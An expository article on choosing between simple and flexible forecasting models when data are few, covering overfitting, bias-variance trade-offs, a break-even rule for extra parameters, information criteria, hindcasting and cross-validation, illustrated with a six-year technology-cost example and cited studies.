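# Simple and flexible forecasting models on small samples: overfitting, out-of-sample ranking and tests of accuracy differences

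## What is a calibration sample, and what is being compared?

Statistical forecasting means predicting future values of a quantity from its past values. Some records are long, such as the hourly prices set by electricity exchanges. Others hold ten or twenty observations, often because they are annual and began only recently. A forecaster with a short record can usually think of several formulas that describe it, from a straight line to curves with many adjustable numbers, but has little data for choosing between them. Adding an adjustable number to a formula never worsens its best fit to the past and nearly always improves it. But it can also make the forecast worse, because the formula may then fit chance patterns in the record that will not recur, a problem called overfitting.

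### Models and parameters

A forecasting model is a formula that turns past data into a prediction. The simplest prediction is a point forecast, a single number with no range around it. A model's parameters are the numbers in the formula that the forecaster estimates from data. A straight line in time, y = a + bt, has two parameters, the starting level a and the yearly change b. A quadratic, y = a + bt + ct², has a third, c, which lets the line bend. In a comparison of two models, the simple model has fewer estimated parameters and the flexible model has more, so a straight line is simple compared with a quadratic but flexible compared with a constant.

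To see what the third parameter does, suppose the cost of some technology has fallen for six years, and the natural logarithms of the yearly costs are 5.0, 4.6, 4.5, 4.0, 3.9 and 3.4. Forecasters often take logs of costs because a steady percentage decline then becomes a straight line. The usual way to estimate the parameters is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between formula and data. This gives y = 5.29 − 0.303t for the line and y = 5.21 − 0.240t − 0.0089t² for the quadratic.

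| Year | Log cost | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.99 | 4.96 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.38 | 4.41 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.08 | 4.11 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 3.48 | 3.45 |
| 9 | unknown | 2.57 | 2.32 |

Over the six recorded years, the two curves are never more than 0.03 apart, and both stay close to the data. The typical miss (the square root of the average squared gap) is 0.090 for the line and 0.087 for the quadratic. But by year nine the curves are 0.24 apart. In the original units, the cost fell from about 148 to 30 over the six years, and the forecasts for year nine are 13.0 from the line and 10.2 from the quadratic. The line's forecast is 28% higher, a difference that could matter to a buyer.

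The disagreement keeps growing because the quadratic's decline gets steeper every year. The textbook page *Nonlinear regression* advises against using quadratic and higher-order trends in forecasting because their extrapolations are often very unrealistic. That is a sensible default, though a cost's decline may really be speeding up. The danger is easier to see with higher-order curves. A polynomial with six parameters passes exactly through all six points, but its forecast for the log cost in year nine is −97.6, a cost of practically zero.

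Many forecasters call the estimation of parameters calibration. In the literature on probability forecasts, the word instead means a match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) gives the standard illustration: on days when a calibrated forecaster puts the chance of rain at 30%, it rains 30% of the time. Calibrating the line and the quadratic above means only finding a, b and c, because these models do not state probabilities.

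### Errors and losses

The error of a point forecast is the forecast minus the outcome. Some authors subtract the forecast from the outcome, which changes only the sign. A loss function turns the error into a penalty, so that forecasts can be compared by their average penalty. With a forecast of 10 and an outcome of 8, the error is 2, the absolute error is 2 and the squared error is 4. The log error is the log of the forecast minus the log of the outcome, here 0.22. Squaring it or taking its absolute value gives a loss.

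Log errors suit quantities that change by factors. The textbook chapter *Error measures* gives an example in which a forecast of 10 against an outcome of 8 is 25% off, while a forecast of 8 against an outcome of 10 is 20% off. The log error has the same magnitude in both cases. The data in the cost example are already in logs, so an ordinary error on that scale is a log error in the cost itself, and an error of 0.24 means the forecast cost is off by a factor of about 1.28.

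The choice of loss can decide which forecast wins. *Error measures* gives the example of a series that alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecast is always 11, and a second follows the zigzag but is always half a unit too low. The second has a lower average absolute error (0.5 against 1) and a lower average squared error (0.25 against 1). If one of the outcomes changes from 10 to 20 and the forecasts stay the same, the zigzag forecast still has the lower absolute error (1.5 against 1.8), but the flat forecast now has the lower squared error (9 against 11.25). Squaring gives the single large miss most of the weight, so one unusual month in a sample of ten can reverse the ranking.

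More data do not solve this problem, as Gneiting (2009) showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* with a simulation of 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster, the "statistician", knows the process that generates the data and always predicts the true average for the day. Another, the "pessimist", predicts 0.05 every day. The statistician has the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. This happens because the average is the best forecast under squared error, while the best forecast under absolute error is the median, the value that the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. In this skewed process the median is less than half the average, so the statistician's forecasts were too high for absolute error. Gneiting concludes that whoever runs a comparison must either announce the loss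 function beforehand or tell the forecasters which feature of the distribution to report. This matters more when one person both builds and scores the models, because that person could otherwise try several losses and keep the one that favours a preferred model.

### Two samples

The calibration sample is the set of observations the forecaster uses to estimate the parameters. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (Serafin and Nitka, 2025) defines it in nearly the same words and adds that the observations need not be consecutive. The calibration sample has n observations, with n = 6 in the cost example. The evaluation sample is the set of P forecasts that the forecaster scores against outcomes not used in the fitting. In the cost example P is still zero, because year nine has not happened.

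In-sample error measures how far a fitted model is from its own calibration data, like the 0.090 and 0.087 above. Out-of-sample error measures how far it is from data it was not fitted to. Only out-of-sample error measures forecasting, and the textbook page *Evaluating forecast accuracy* warns that in-sample errors do not reliably indicate how large true forecast errors will be.

In-sample and out-of-sample error can even rank two models in opposite orders. *Simplicity in forecasting* (Kolassa, 2016), a talk to practitioners, described 10,000 simulated monthly series, each with 12 months for fitting and 12 for scoring. Every series had a weak seasonal pattern, with at most 16 units between the lowest and highest months, and random noise with a standard deviation of 30. One model matched the process that generated the data. It estimated a level and the strength of the seasonal pattern, whose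 shape it took as known. The other model estimated only a level. The correct model had the lower error in-sample but the higher error out-of-sample, and it did not forecast better than the simple one in any month of the year. The simulation shows that this can happen even under conditions that favour the flexible model, but not how often it happens with real data, where the patterns may be stronger and nobody knows their shape. It happens because the estimated parameters vary so much from one small sample to the next, and one can calculate this variation exactly for the line and the quadratic.

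A short record makes both samples small, because they draw on the same observations. Serafin and Nitka could calibrate their electricity price models on up to 728 days and then score daily forecasts over four years. Someone with twelve annual values has no such room. If that person calibrates on six years at a time and forecasts three years ahead, the first forecast is for year nine and the last for year twelve, so P is 4. In general a record of N observations yields N − n − h + 1 forecasts, where h, the horizon, is the number of steps ahead. Raising n to steady the estimates lowers P one for one. The four forecasts also share most of their calibration data, so they carry less information than four separate trials would. (Refitting a model at a series of past dates in this way goes by the name of hindcasting.)

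There is no fixed minimum sample size. *Forecasting very short time series*, from the same textbook, says the often-quoted minimum of 30 observations for one popular family of models has no justification. The only theoretical limit it accepts is that there must be more observations than parameters. In practice, it says, one usually needs substantially more, depending on the noise and the number of parameters. Adding older observations is not always a solution, because they may come from a time when the quantity behaved differently. Serafin and Nitka met this problem in European electricity prices before and during the energy crisis that began in 2022. They note that using too much data is usually a safer mistake than using too little, but a forecaster with an annual series that began a decade ago has no older data to add.

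### Null hypothesis, p-value, size and power

Suppose the line and the quadratic each made ten forecasts, and the line came closer to the actual value eight times. A hypothesis test is a way to judge whether luck could easily have produced that result.

The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, in this case that the two models are equally accurate. For a count of wins, this means that each model has an even chance of making the closer forecast each time. Tests that use the size of the errors have a different null hypothesis, that the two models have the same expected loss.

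The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If the ten contests are independent, the chance under the null hypothesis that one model or the other wins eight or more is 112 in 1,024, so the p-value is about 0.11. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as "statistically significant", and the tester rejects the null hypothesis. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the calculation depends on every assumption behind the test, not just the null hypothesis. A small p-value may mean that one model is better, that the ten contests were not independent, or that someone ran many comparisons and reported the most striking one.

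The p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.11 does not mean an 11% chance that the models are equally good, because the calculation assumes that they are. This mistake is very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings of this sort in every group, including statisticians and people who teach research methods.

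The size of a test is how often it rejects the null hypothesis when the null hypothesis is true. For a 5% test, this should be 5% of the time. With ten contests, rejecting at eight or more wins for either model gives a size of 11%, and rejecting at nine or more gives 2%, so no cut-off gives exactly 5%. Many tests of forecast accuracy have a related but less visible problem, because their nominal 5% is a large-sample approximation and their true size in a small sample can be quite different.

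Power is how often a test rejects when a difference of a given size exists. Suppose the line is the better model and comes closer 70% of the time in the long run. A rule that requires nine wins out of ten would detect this only about 15% of the time. When P is small, a failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that two models are equal. Even well-powered tests often disagree. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if a real difference exists and two independent studies each have 80% power to find it, there is a 32% chance that only one reports a significant result.

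### Two questions

A comparison of forecasting models can serve two purposes, which call for different evidence. One is to choose a model. Someone who needs a figure for year nine cannot wait for proof, and has to judge whether the line or the quadratic should be expected to come closer, given six observations and whatever else is known. The other is to establish a claim about which model forecasts better. Someone who has seen the line beat the quadratic in eight contests out of ten, and wants to report that lines forecast such costs better, has to show that the gap is larger than chance would readily produce.

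The two questions can have different answers. With a p-value of 0.11, the evidence that the line is more accurate falls short of the usual standard, but nothing in the record favours the quadratic. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, examined what happens when forecasters use the second question to settle the first, keeping the simple model unless a 5% test rejects it. They call this a "simplicity booster" and suspect that it may favour the simple model more than accuracy warrants. As a benchmark they cite the Akaike information criterion, a standard score that rewards fit and penalises each parameter. In large samples, choosing the model with the better score is equivalent to testing at a significance level of almost 16%. A forecaster who only has to choose a model can reasonably accept the flexible one on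 weaker evidence than would be needed to publish a claim that it is better.

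## When does an extra parameter improve a forecast?

An extra parameter lets a model follow a pattern that a simpler model misses. But the forecaster has to estimate the parameter from noisy data, and the estimation error carries over into the forecast. The parameter improves the forecast if it removes more error than it adds. With squared-error loss, one can calculate both amounts.

### Noise, bias and estimation variance

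Suppose a quantity follows a true path plus random noise, which averages zero and has variance s². Imagine rerunning history many times, with the same path but new noise each time, and refitting the model in every run. The forecasts for a given future date would vary from run to run. Let F be the forecast in one run and M the average forecast over all runs. Let f be the value of the true path on that date and e the noise, so that the outcome is f + e. The forecast error then has three parts:

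F − (f + e) = (F − M) + (M − f) − e

Squaring the right-hand side and averaging over the runs gives three squared terms and three cross products. The cross products average zero, because e is new noise with no connection to the calibration sample, M − f is a fixed number, and F − M averages zero by the definition of M. What remains is the bias-variance decomposition:

expected squared error = s² + (M − f)² + average of (F − M)²

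The first term is noise, which no model can predict. M − f is the bias, the error that would remain if the forecaster could average the model's forecasts over many samples. The last term is the estimation variance, which measures how much the forecast varies from sample to sample. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, uses this split to show why explanation and prediction can require different models. Someone testing a theory wants a small bias, while a forecaster wants the smallest total and may accept some bias to get it.

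### A line and a quadratic on six points

One can calculate the estimation variance exactly for a line and a quadratic fitted to six yearly observations, as in the cost example. The noise in each year has variance s² and is independent of the noise in other years. The quadratic can be written as a sum of three patterns: a level (1 in every year), a tilt and a bend. The line uses only the level and the tilt.

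| Year | Tilt | Bend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 41 |

Over the six recorded years, the tilt values sum to zero, as do the bend values and the yearly products of tilt and bend. As a result, adding the bend does not change the estimates of the level and the tilt. The errors in the three estimates are also uncorrelated, so their variances can be added.

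Least squares estimates how much of a pattern the data contain by multiplying each observation by the pattern's value for that year, adding the results and dividing by the sum of the squared pattern values. This sum of squares is 6 for the level, 17.5 for the tilt and 84 for the bend (25 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 1 + 25). The variance of each estimate is s² divided by the pattern's sum of squares. A forecast multiplies each estimate by the pattern's value in the forecast year, which multiplies the variance by the square of that value.

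For year seven, one step ahead, the line's estimation variance is s²/6 + 3.5²s²/17.5, or 0.87s². Estimating the quadratic's bend adds 14²s²/84, or 2.33s², for a total of 3.2s². For year nine, three steps ahead, the line's estimation variance is s²/6 + 5.5²s²/17.5, or 1.90s². The bend adds 41²s²/84, or 20.0s², for a total of 21.9s².

The reason is that the quadratic forecast depends heavily on a few observations. Both forecasts are weighted sums of the six data points. For year nine, the last point has a weight of 0.95 in the line's forecast and 3.39 in the quadratic's. If noise makes that observation 0.1 too high, the line's forecast rises by about 0.1 and the quadratic's by 0.34.

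In the cost example, s is about 0.12 when estimated from the quadratic's misses. (This is the square root of the sum of their squares divided by three, the number of observations minus the number of parameters. The estimate is rough because it uses so little data.) Estimation error alone would then typically put the forecast of the year-nine cost off by a factor of 1.2 with the line and 1.8 with the quadratic.

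### The break-even rule

The line's forecast is more stable than the quadratic's, but it is biased if the true path bends. If the path contains an amount d of the bend pattern, the line's forecast for year nine is off by 41d on average, a squared bias of 41²d². The quadratic avoids this bias but has 41²s²/84 more estimation variance. The factor 41² cancels, so the quadratic has the lower expected squared error only if d² is greater than s²/84. The true amount of bend must therefore exceed s/√84, which is the standard error of the estimated bend, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value over repeated samples.

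For year seven the factor is 14² instead, and it cancels too. So the break-even point is the same at every horizon, but choosing the wrong model adds much more error at long horizons. If there is no bend, the quadratic's expected squared error, including noise, is 2.2 times the line's one step ahead and 7.9 times three steps ahead. If the bend is twice its standard error, the line's expected squared error is 2.7 times the quadratic's one step ahead and 3.6 times three steps ahead.

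The same cancellation occurs when any single parameter is added to a linear regression, as long as the larger model has the right form, the noise is independent with constant variance, and the process does not change. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, reach almost the same rule by averaging over the values that the explanatory variables might take. With 50 observations, their break-even point is 0.98 standard errors. Hagerty and Srinivasan (1991), in *Comparing the Predictive Powers of Alternative Multiple Regression Models*, express the condition in terms of R², the share of the variance that a model explains. For one extra parameter, the true gain in R² must exceed the unexplained share divided by n. Several extra parameters have no single break-even point for all horizons, because one parameter may matter more for next year's forecast and another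 for the forecast ten years ahead.

In the cost example, the standard error of the quadratic's c is about 0.020. A bend of that size would mean the yearly fall in cost sped up from 20% at the start of the record to 32% at the end. Leaving out a weaker bend would improve the forecast, even if the bend were real. The estimated c is −0.0089, less than half its standard error.

Shmueli lists the conditions that favour leaving a variable out: noisy data, a small true effect, high correlation with the variables already in the model, and a small sample or a narrow range of the omitted variable. A short time series often meets all of them. Over six years, for example, t and t² have a correlation of 0.98, so the data contain little separate information about the trend's curvature.

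Whether to include an extra variable usually matters less when a forecast stays within the range of past data. Castle and colleagues calculate that, with 50 observations and no changes in the process, dropping a useless variable lowers the expected squared error by only 2%, while dropping one whose true effect is four standard errors raises it by 30%. They then let the variable jump by four standard deviations in the forecast period, with its new value known in advance. Dropping the useless variable now lowers the expected squared error by 29%, and dropping the important one multiplies it by 5.6. A trend forecast resembles the case with the jump, because future dates always lie outside the calibration sample.

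### Using an estimate in place of the true size

The rule depends on the parameter's true size, which the forecaster never sees. The estimate differs from it by about one standard error, which is also the break-even value. A forecaster who keeps a parameter whenever its estimate exceeds one standard error will therefore keep many useless ones. If the true bend is zero, normally distributed noise will produce an estimate that large about 32% of the time.

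Castle and colleagues derive a stricter cut-off. When an estimate is measured in standard errors, its square is on average about 1 plus the square of the true size, because the noise in the estimate contributes 1. At the break-even point the expected square is therefore 2, so they recommend keeping a variable if its estimate exceeds √2, or about 1.4, standard errors. This corresponds to a test at the 16% level, which the Akaike criterion also implies.

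The 16% cut-off still leads to many wrong choices. The published version of *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* reports that a variable whose true coefficient is two standard errors passes the 16% test 72% of the time. It passes the conventional 5% test only 51% of the time, so a forecaster using that test would drop a useful variable in almost half of all samples.

The next table gives the expected squared error of the year-nine forecast, in units of s², for a forecaster who always uses the line, one who always uses the quadratic, and one who uses the quadratic only when the estimated bend exceeds the cut-off of 1.4 standard errors. The calculation assumes normal noise and a known s.

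| True bend, in standard errors | Always line | Always quadratic | Choose by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 23 | 14 |
| 1 | 23 | 23 | 27 |
| 2 | 83 | 23 | 36 |
| 3 | 183 | 23 | 28 |

Choosing the model by the estimated bend protects against the worst errors, but it is never the best of the three strategies, and at the break-even point it is worse than always using either model. This is because the quadratic gets chosen mostly when noise has exaggerated the bend. If the true bend is one standard error, the estimates that pass the cut-off average about two standard errors. Castle and colleagues' formula leaves this effect out because it averages the two models' usual errors by how often each is chosen, so it slightly understates the forecast error from selection.

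No cut-off avoids the problem, because the six points contain too little information about the bend. The forecaster has to use outside knowledge, such as whether similar technologies showed a bend in longer records. Another option is to keep the bend but shrink its estimate towards zero, which avoids an all-or-nothing choice.

Castle and colleagues find that the rule of one standard error still applies when the averages of the variables shift. But they warn that an irrelevant variable can then harm a forecast more, because a shift in its average changes the forecast but not the outcome.

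### Why a correct model can lose

The break-even rule explains why the correct model forecast less accurately than the simple one in Kolassa's simulation. The correct model had to estimate the strength of a seasonal effect that rose from 0 in January to 16 in June and July and fell back to 0 in December. The true strength was 1. With 12 observations and a noise standard deviation of 30, the standard error of the estimated strength is 1.58. The true strength is only 0.63 standard errors, so under the rule the simple model should forecast better.

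It also predicts which months favor the simple model most. In every month, the estimation variance the correct model adds is 2.5 times the squared bias it removes. Both are largest in the months whose seasonal effect is furthest from the yearly average of 9.3: January and December, at 0, and June and July, at 16. Kolassa singles out these four months as the correct model's worst. In March and October, when the effect is 9, the two models are practically equal. The correct model's expected squared error is about 4% higher than the simple model's over the whole year, and about 12% higher in January.

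These losses are modest and depend on the short record. With three years of monthly data, the standard error would fall to 0.91 and the correct model would have a slight advantage. Hagerty and Srinivasan's condition leads to the same conclusion. The seasonal pattern accounts for about 3% of the variance in the series, but with 12 observations it would need to account for about 8% to be worth estimating.

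The simulation also shows that the model with the more accurate forecasts is not necessarily the true one. The simple model forecast more accurately even though the series had a seasonal pattern. Someone who concluded from this result that there was no pattern might keep using the simple model after enough data had accumulated to estimate the pattern well.

### Do researchers worry too much about bias?

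Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, argue that researchers neglect estimation variance more often than they neglect bias. They use "bias bias" to mean the habit of preferring models that are likely to have low bias while paying little attention to variance. Researchers show this habit when they judge a model by its fit to past data, which doesn't reveal the error that estimation variance adds to forecasts. The paper cites an estimate that thousands of psychology articles use a good fit as the only evidence for a model. It also describes a competition to predict insurance purchases, in which many entrants abandoned simple models for finely tuned ones that fitted better. A later analysis found that estimation variance accounted for most of the differences between the entries.

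Wübben and Wangenheim compared two ways of predicting which customers were still active. One was a probability model calibrated on 40 weeks of purchases, and the other was a rule that classed customers as inactive if they had bought nothing for a set period. Over the next 40 weeks, the rule was right for 83% of clothing customers and the model for 75%. For airline customers, the figures were 77% and 74%, and for music customers both methods were right 77% of the time. But experienced managers had chosen the rule's cut-off periods, so it benefited from knowledge outside the sample as well as from its simplicity. A simple rule with a badly chosen cut-off might have done much worse.

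Brighton and Gigerenzer also made a cleaner comparison, using London's daily temperatures in 2000. They drew 50 days at random, fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 12, and predicted the temperature on the other days, repeating this 5,000 times. The in-sample error fell with every added degree, but the out-of-sample error fell at first and then rose, and was lowest for models of low to intermediate complexity. The test required little extrapolation because the test days lay among the fitted days. The high-degree curves would probably have done much worse at predicting the following year.

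Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in estimation variance. Brighton and Gigerenzer show this with "take-the-best", a rule for judging which of two German cities is larger. It checks clues, such as whether a city has an airport or a university, from most to least reliable, and decides on the first clue that differs between the cities. A variant has the same form and number of parameters but reassesses each clue's reliability given the clues before it. The variant fitted the sample better but predicted worse at nearly all sample sizes. On one artificial data set the variant predicted better, although take-the-best could represent that data set without bias. A rule that looks simple may therefore have high estimation variance, so its variance has to be measured.

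These examples show that ignoring estimation variance can make forecasts less accurate, but not that simple models usually forecast better, and Brighton and Gigerenzer do not claim that they do. They recommend comparing models of different kinds, and say that simplicity helps most when observations are sparse and the causes poorly understood. Adding complexity can even reduce variance, for example by averaging the forecasts of several models.

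The case for simplicity weakens when the signal is strong. In the six-point example, if the true bend is three standard errors, the line's expected squared error for year nine is eight times the quadratic's. Kolassa's warning concerns weak signals, and the same talk begins with a well-known series of airline passenger numbers to make the point that forecasters should include important drivers.

More data also help the flexible model. Doubling the record from six years to twelve divides the standard error of c by six, because the added years are further from the middle of the record, and a bend shows most clearly towards the ends. The quadratic's estimation variance three steps ahead falls from 21.9s² to 3.3s². A bend that was too weak to estimate after six years may be worth estimating after twelve, if the process has stayed the same.

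Finally, the simple form may be badly wrong. A straight line cannot describe temperatures that rise until summer and then fall, and more days of data would reduce the estimation variance but not the bias. The quadratic can have this problem too. If a cost is approaching a floor set by the price of its raw materials, a curve that falls more and more steeply may be further from the truth than the line, and then the extra parameter adds both bias and variance.

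## How are candidate models ranked when data are few?

An extra parameter improves forecasts if its true effect exceeds about one standard error, but the forecaster knows only the estimate. The forecaster must therefore rank a line and a quadratic using the same short record to which both were fitted. One way is to fit both models to every observation in the calibration sample, then penalize the quadratic for its third coefficient. The other, hindcasting, is to hold back part of the record, forecast it with both models and compare their errors.

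### Scores from the calibration sample

An information criterion is a score that adds a penalty for parameters to a measure of misfit, and the model with the lowest score wins. The textbook page *Selecting predictors* gives three for models fitted by least squares. They use the residual sum of squares (RSS), the sum of the squared gaps between model and data:

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln(n)

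AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

Here k counts every estimated parameter, including the variance of the noise, so it is 3 for the line and 4 for the quadratic.

AIC, the Akaike information criterion, is designed to select the model whose predicted distribution is closest to the process that generated the data. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-probability lost by using the model in place of the truth. AICc has the same purpose but corrects a bias in small samples, where AIC tends to select models with too many parameters. Hurvich and Tsai (1993), in *A Corrected Akaike Information Criterion for Vector Autoregressive Model Selection*, report that AICc selects better models in small samples. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) repeats a common rule of thumb, which is to use AICc whenever n/k is below 40. For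 the quadratic, that means any record shorter than 160 observations.

BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, is instead meant to select the model with the highest probability given the data (*Recent advances in statistical methodology applied to the Hjort liver index*, 2026). If one of the candidates is the true model, BIC will select it given enough observations. *Selecting predictors* nevertheless recommends AIC or AICc for forecasting, because a true model rarely exists and, even if one does, it may not forecast best. The choice may matter little. In the textbook's forecasts of US consumption from up to four predictors, AIC and AICc select all four and BIC leaves out industrial production, but the two models have the same cross-validated error to three decimals.

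The quadratic's RSS is never higher than the line's, but the quadratic ranks above the line under AIC only if it lowers n ln(RSS/n) by more than 2, the penalty for one extra parameter. Its RSS must therefore be less than e^(−2/n) times the line's. Under BIC the penalty is ln(n) instead of 2. Under AICc it is 2 plus the difference between the two models' corrections, which are 3.0 for the line and 5.7 for the quadratic when n = 12. The total penalty is then 4.7, so the ratio of the quadratic's RSS to the line's must be below e^(−4.7/12), or 0.68. The table also gives the chance that the quadratic ranks above the line when the true path is straight and the noise is normal.

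| Criterion | Required RSS ratio, n = 12 | Chance of a needless quadratic | Required RSS ratio, n = 6 | Chance of a needless quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 0.85 | 23% | 0.72 | 36% |
| BIC | 0.81 | 18% | 0.74 | 38% |
| AICc | 0.68 | 7% | 0.007 | 0.02% |

In the six-year cost example, the quadratic's RSS is 0.94 of the line's, so all three criteria choose the line. But with so few observations, AIC accepts an unneeded term much more often than its large-sample rate of 16% suggests. *Selecting predictors* states that BIC never chooses a larger model than AIC, which is true only for samples of at least eight observations. In smaller samples, BIC's penalty per parameter, ln(n), is below AIC's penalty of 2.

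At n = 6, AICc all but rules out the quadratic, because the estimated bend would have to be 21 times its standard error to pass the threshold. The denominator n − k − 1 is 2 for the line and 1 for the quadratic, which makes the corrections 12 and 40. For a cubic the denominator is zero, so AICc is undefined. The corrections are needed because these criteria score a model's whole predicted distribution, including its estimate of the noise, and a quadratic through six points leaves only three degrees of freedom for that estimate. Sometimes the curve passes very close to all six points by luck, and the fitted model then assigns almost no probability to ordinary outcomes. AICc's correction accounts for how much this worsens predictions on average.

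That drawback does not affect someone who needs only a point forecast. For them, a threshold of 21 standard errors is too strict, because the quadratic would be far better even if the true bend were only three standard errors. The AICc result seems more sensibly read as a warning that six points are too few to estimate three coefficients and the noise than as evidence against a bend. AIC and BIC are not safe alternatives with so few points. *Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction* (2008) finds that AIC, BIC and AICc can all distort a model's performance when the number of parameters is not small compared with n.

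*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that information criteria such as AIC can compare only models scored on the same data in the same way. They cannot compare a trend fitted to twelve yearly costs with a model of the eleven yearly changes. The same review cites a proof that, in large samples, choosing the model with the lowest AIC is equivalent to choosing the one with the lowest squared error in one-step forecasts. That model may not be the best for forecasting three or ten years ahead.

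Information criteria assume that the future will resemble the calibration sample. Castle and colleagues note that criteria such as Akaike's came out of the theory of stationary processes, whose statistical properties do not change over time, and that forecasters agree much less on how to choose models when shifts occur. Suppose a log cost falls by 0.3 a year until year six and then stays flat through year twelve, with no noise. A quadratic fitted to these data has only 8% of the residual sum of squares of a straight line, so it wins under every criterion. But its curve turns upward after year nine. If the cost stays flat, the quadratic's forecast for year fifteen is twice the actual cost and the line's is half of it. The criteria ranked the two models by how well they fit the break, which is little evidence of how well they forecast after it.

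### Hindcasting step by step

The simplest hindcast uses a fixed origin, which means that all forecasts start from the same date. With twelve yearly values, for example, the forecaster fits each model to years one to six, forecasts years seven to twelve, and compares the errors. This gives only one forecast per model at each horizon. Svetunkov (2025) warns in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a shift in level can then make a poor model look better than a more suitable one.

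Moving the origin forward gives more forecasts at each horizon. After forecasting year seven from years one to six, the forecaster adds year seven to the data, refits both models and forecasts year eight. With an expanding window, the forecaster keeps all earlier years in the calibration sample, so the last fit uses years one to eleven. With a rolling window, the forecaster drops the oldest year each time, so the last fit uses years six to eleven. Both methods give six one-step forecasts but only four three-step ones.

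A rolling window is useful if old data mislead, and it measures accuracy at one constant n, but it discards observations. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) reports that most practitioners favour the expanding window, especially for short series. In the example of the cost that stops falling, hindcasts from year six onward would also show that a forecast of no change would have been exactly right every year, which the fit conceals. No scheme can reveal a break that has not happened yet, such as a cost that begins to level off in year thirteen when the data cover only the first twelve years.

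The six-year cost example is long enough for a small hindcast. When both models are fitted to the first four years, the line's forecast of log cost in year five is off by 0.15 and the quadratic's by 0.28. When they are fitted to the first five years, the line's forecast for year six is off by 0.16 and the quadratic's by 0.26. Both of the quadratic's errors come from estimated curvature that was mostly noise. The curvature was negative after four years, which made the forecast too low, and positive after five, which made the next forecast too high.

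The blog post *on inefficiency of pseudo out of sample* (2017) presents work by Hirano and Wright showing that holding data back to choose models by their hindcasts uses the data inefficiently. They also found that bagging, which averages the results over many resampled versions of the data, can recover much of the lost efficiency.

### Leaving out one year at a time

Leave-one-out cross-validation partly avoids this problem. The forecaster removes one observation, fits the model to the others, predicts the removed value and repeats this for every observation. Six observations then give six errors, each from a model fitted to five points.

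| Typical miss in log cost | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample, six years | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| Leave-one-out, six years | 0.130 | 0.188 |
| One-step hindcast, two years | 0.155 | 0.268 |

The quadratic's small in-sample lead disappears when the scored year is left out of the fit. The leave-one-out errors are smaller than the hindcast errors because, as in the test on London temperatures, most of the missing values lie between values used in the fit. Only removing year six produces a genuine forecast, and the quadratic's error for that year is 0.26.

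*Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) uses a model estimated on all the other years, both earlier and later, to predict each year. The economic series were short, so any split would have left either the estimation sample (n) or the number of test forecasts (P) too small.

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation*, show that ordinary cross-validation works for purely autoregressive models if the errors are uncorrelated, even though it uses later years to predict earlier ones. These models predict a series only from its own recent values. If the errors are correlated, the years on either side of a held-out year share some of its noise, so a curve that fits the noise passes close to the held-out value and looks accurate.

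*Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes one remedy, a version of cross-validation that also drops a few observations on each side of the one to predict. With twelve years of data and a gap of two years on each side, seven years remain for fitting when the predicted year is in the middle of the record. That is enough for a simple model, but for the quadratic it is little better than a six-year window.

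*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* recommends cross-validation over hindcasting when series are short, provided the forecaster checks the errors for correlation and first deals with any trend, for example by modelling yearly changes. This is reasonable advice for series that fluctuate around a level. But when forecasters compare trend curves, they are trying to determine the shape of the trend, so they cannot remove it beforehand. In that case the few genuine forecasts deserve more attention than so small a sample would usually get, and forecasters can at least check whether they agree with the leave-one-out ranking.

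### Loss, horizon, scale and split

Even with the scheme settled, several choices can reverse a ranking. One is the loss function, as the zigzag series and Gneiting's simulation showed for point forecasts, and the same is true for probability forecasts. Jewson (2018), in *Probabilistic temperature forecasting*, compares forecasts of 10% and 0% for an event with a true chance of 4%. The 0% forecast does better on the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability, because it is closer to 4%. The 10% forecast does better on the likelihood, which is the probability a forecast assigned to what happened, because the event eventually occurs and the 0% forecast then gets the worst possible score. This is one reason AIC, which is based on the likelihood, can rank models differently from a hindcast scored by squared error.

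The ranking of models can depend on the forecast horizon, because different errors dominate at short and long horizons. Suppose six yearly observations lie around a line whose yearly change is a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. One step ahead, a fitted line has an expected squared error of 1.87 times the noise variance, compared with 2.04 for a forecast that repeats the last value, which carries all the noise of a single year. Three steps ahead, the figures are 2.90 and 2.36, because the error in the line's slope then adds more than the drift that the no-change forecast ignores. A short record provides more one-step errors than three-step errors, so forecasters may rank models by the one-step errors, which here would select the worse model for a three-year plan.

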